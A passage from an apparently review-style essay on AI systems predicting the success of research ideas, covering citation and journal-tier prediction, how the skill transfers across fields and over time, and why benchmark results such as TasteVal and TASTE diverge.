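The accuracies in different rows are not comparable, because the tasks differ.

Only Tong and colleagues report how accuracy changed as the amount of data grew, and their results allow a rough estimate of *b*, the gain from ten times as much data. Their smaller model gained 19.2 points and their larger one 13.0. If accuracy rose with the logarithm of the number of pairs from the first pair on, *b* is about 3 points for the smaller model and 2 for the larger. If the rise began after a thousand pairs, *b* is about 7 and 5. An AI that had learned from a field's papers, counting each paper as 0.1 outcomes, led one scientist by 1.1*b*, or roughly 2 to 8 percentage points. That lead is useful, but much smaller than one would expect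 from the raw counts of outcomes.

Other results show that the number of examples is only part of the explanation. The same 6,000 pairs of ideas raised GPT-4.1's accuracy by 25 points but the older GPT-3.5 Turbo's by only 9. GPT-4.1 probably gained more because it reasons better and knows more recent research. Gong and colleagues used a few thousand examples in every field, but their best model reached 85.5% in psychology and only 55.0% in public administration.

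Models seem to learn much less from reading without labels. Leading general models have read far more papers than any scientist, but 11 of them averaged 31.1% on the management pitches, only six points above guessing. Training on a few thousand labelled examples added more than 25 points for much smaller models. Perhaps a model mostly learns from the labels how to use what it has already read. On citations, however, a strong general model did almost as well as Tong and colleagues' best trained model.

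#### How far the skill transfers

Training on citations improved predictions of other measures of success. It raised the accuracy of Tong and colleagues' smaller model from 65.3% to 79.4% when predicting which of two conference submissions got better review scores. The improvement remained when both papers came from the same author, so the model had learned more than which laboratories are famous.

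Models trained on journal tiers did worse outside their own field. A version of GPT-4.1 trained on management papers scored 55.0% in management but averaged 37.9% in seven other social sciences. The smallest model, with four billion parameters, fell from 59.2% to 32.4%. Leaderboard training also transferred only partly. The small model trained on language-processing results scored 45.7% on other subjects, about the same as GPT-5 without special training.

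The examples also go out of date. Gong and colleagues trained a model on management papers from 2015 to 2020 and tested it on papers from 2025 onwards. It scored 46.7%, compared with 58.3% for a model trained on recent papers, though it also had about a quarter fewer training examples. Its improvement over guessing was about two-thirds as large. It mostly erred by putting too many papers in the top tier, probably because journals have become more selective.

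An AI cannot avoid this by using only recent papers, because it has to wait for outcomes, as scientists do. Li and Jacobson (2026), in *MIRAI*, collected nearly three million arXiv papers and trained a model to predict citations over five years. When they tested it on papers from 2021, the newest papers in its training data with five full years of citations were from 2015, so they used citation counts over shorter periods for newer papers. The predictions had a rank correlation of 0.62 with the actual citations.

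Measuring success in several ways can provide more labels. In *SCIIMPACT*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built 215,928 pairs across 19 fields, using citations, awards, patents, media attention, and the popularity of code, datasets and models. A small model trained on all seven measures did better on average than much larger models without this training. However, all seven measure how people received a piece of work, not whether its main claim was true.

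Scientists' own ratings provide the fewest examples. The system that learned the preferences of seven quantum researchers had only 15 comparisons from each. In the TASTE study, Baig and colleagues showed models some of the researchers' earlier preferences. This helped some models, such as GPT-5.6 Sol, but not others, such as Claude Opus 5. The models often learned shortcuts from the examples, such as which techniques a particular researcher liked.

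#### From judging ideas to having them

Tong and colleagues also used their trained judge to train another model to propose ideas. In a vote, three strong language models preferred its ideas to those of the same model without this training 81.5% of the time. Nobody tested the ideas, so the result shows only that the model learned to write proposals that other models rate highly.

### Why the results diverge

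| Test | What decides the right answer | What the AI has to choose | How the AI compares with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| TasteVal | The score an experiment produces | The next experiment | Ahead of the best expert attempt |
| Anthropic's detours | Another model, in hindsight | The next step | Ahead where people went wrong, behind where they did well |
| Pairs of AI ideas | Benchmark results | The better of two ideas | Ahead of a vote by five researchers |
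| Journal tiers | Where the paper appeared | A tier for each pitch | Ahead of editors |
| TASTE | Researchers' preferences | The better of two proposals | Behind other researchers |
| IdeaTaste | What a community published | A problem and an approach | Far behind the community |
| Anthropic's supervision problem | A scoring rule that people wrote | Every experiment in the investigation | Ahead of two researchers, with many more working hours |

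Quick feedback accounts for some of the pattern. In TasteVal, a model can try something, see a reliable score and adjust, many times within one attempt. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method, the models' advantage roughly halved. They also checked about 1,600 experiments, including failed ones, from the best tenth of runs and found no component new to the literature. The models' lead in TasteVal therefore comes from tuning, combining and modifying known methods.

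AI systems beat experts at predicting benchmark results but lost to them at predicting experts' preferences in TASTE. Lack of training may explain more of TASTE's result than the difference between predicting results and predicting opinions. The systems that won had trained on thousands of labelled examples, and the models in TASTE had not. On journal tiers, which reflect editors' and referees' opinions, untrained models also did badly, while trained ones beat the editors. Someone could check this explanation by training a model on several thousand preferences, though if researchers agree with each other only slightly more often than chance, many of the labels would be noise.

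Most of the AI systems' wins are in choosing experiments or comparing ideas after someone else has chosen the problem. Jaffe and Sherburn note that their tasks do not measure the choice of problems, and Anthropic reports that large gaps remain when Claude has to choose goals. It is still unclear whether AI systems find choosing problems harder than choosing experiments. In *IdeaTaste*, agents matched people's problems far more often than their approaches, but human papers also matched each other's problems more often, since a problem is less specific than an approach. Compared with the human level, Llama 4 Scout did about equally badly on both. These matches also don't show whether the agents can choose problems that will turn out to matter.

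None of these tests had a scientist and an AI choose between the same projects, then ran the projects each chose and waited to see which mattered. In machine learning, it takes about eight years to settle which projects mattered, so a test that began now would finish around 2034. A shorter test could score each project after a year by whether it worked, and would need to run some projects that both the scientist and the AI rejected.
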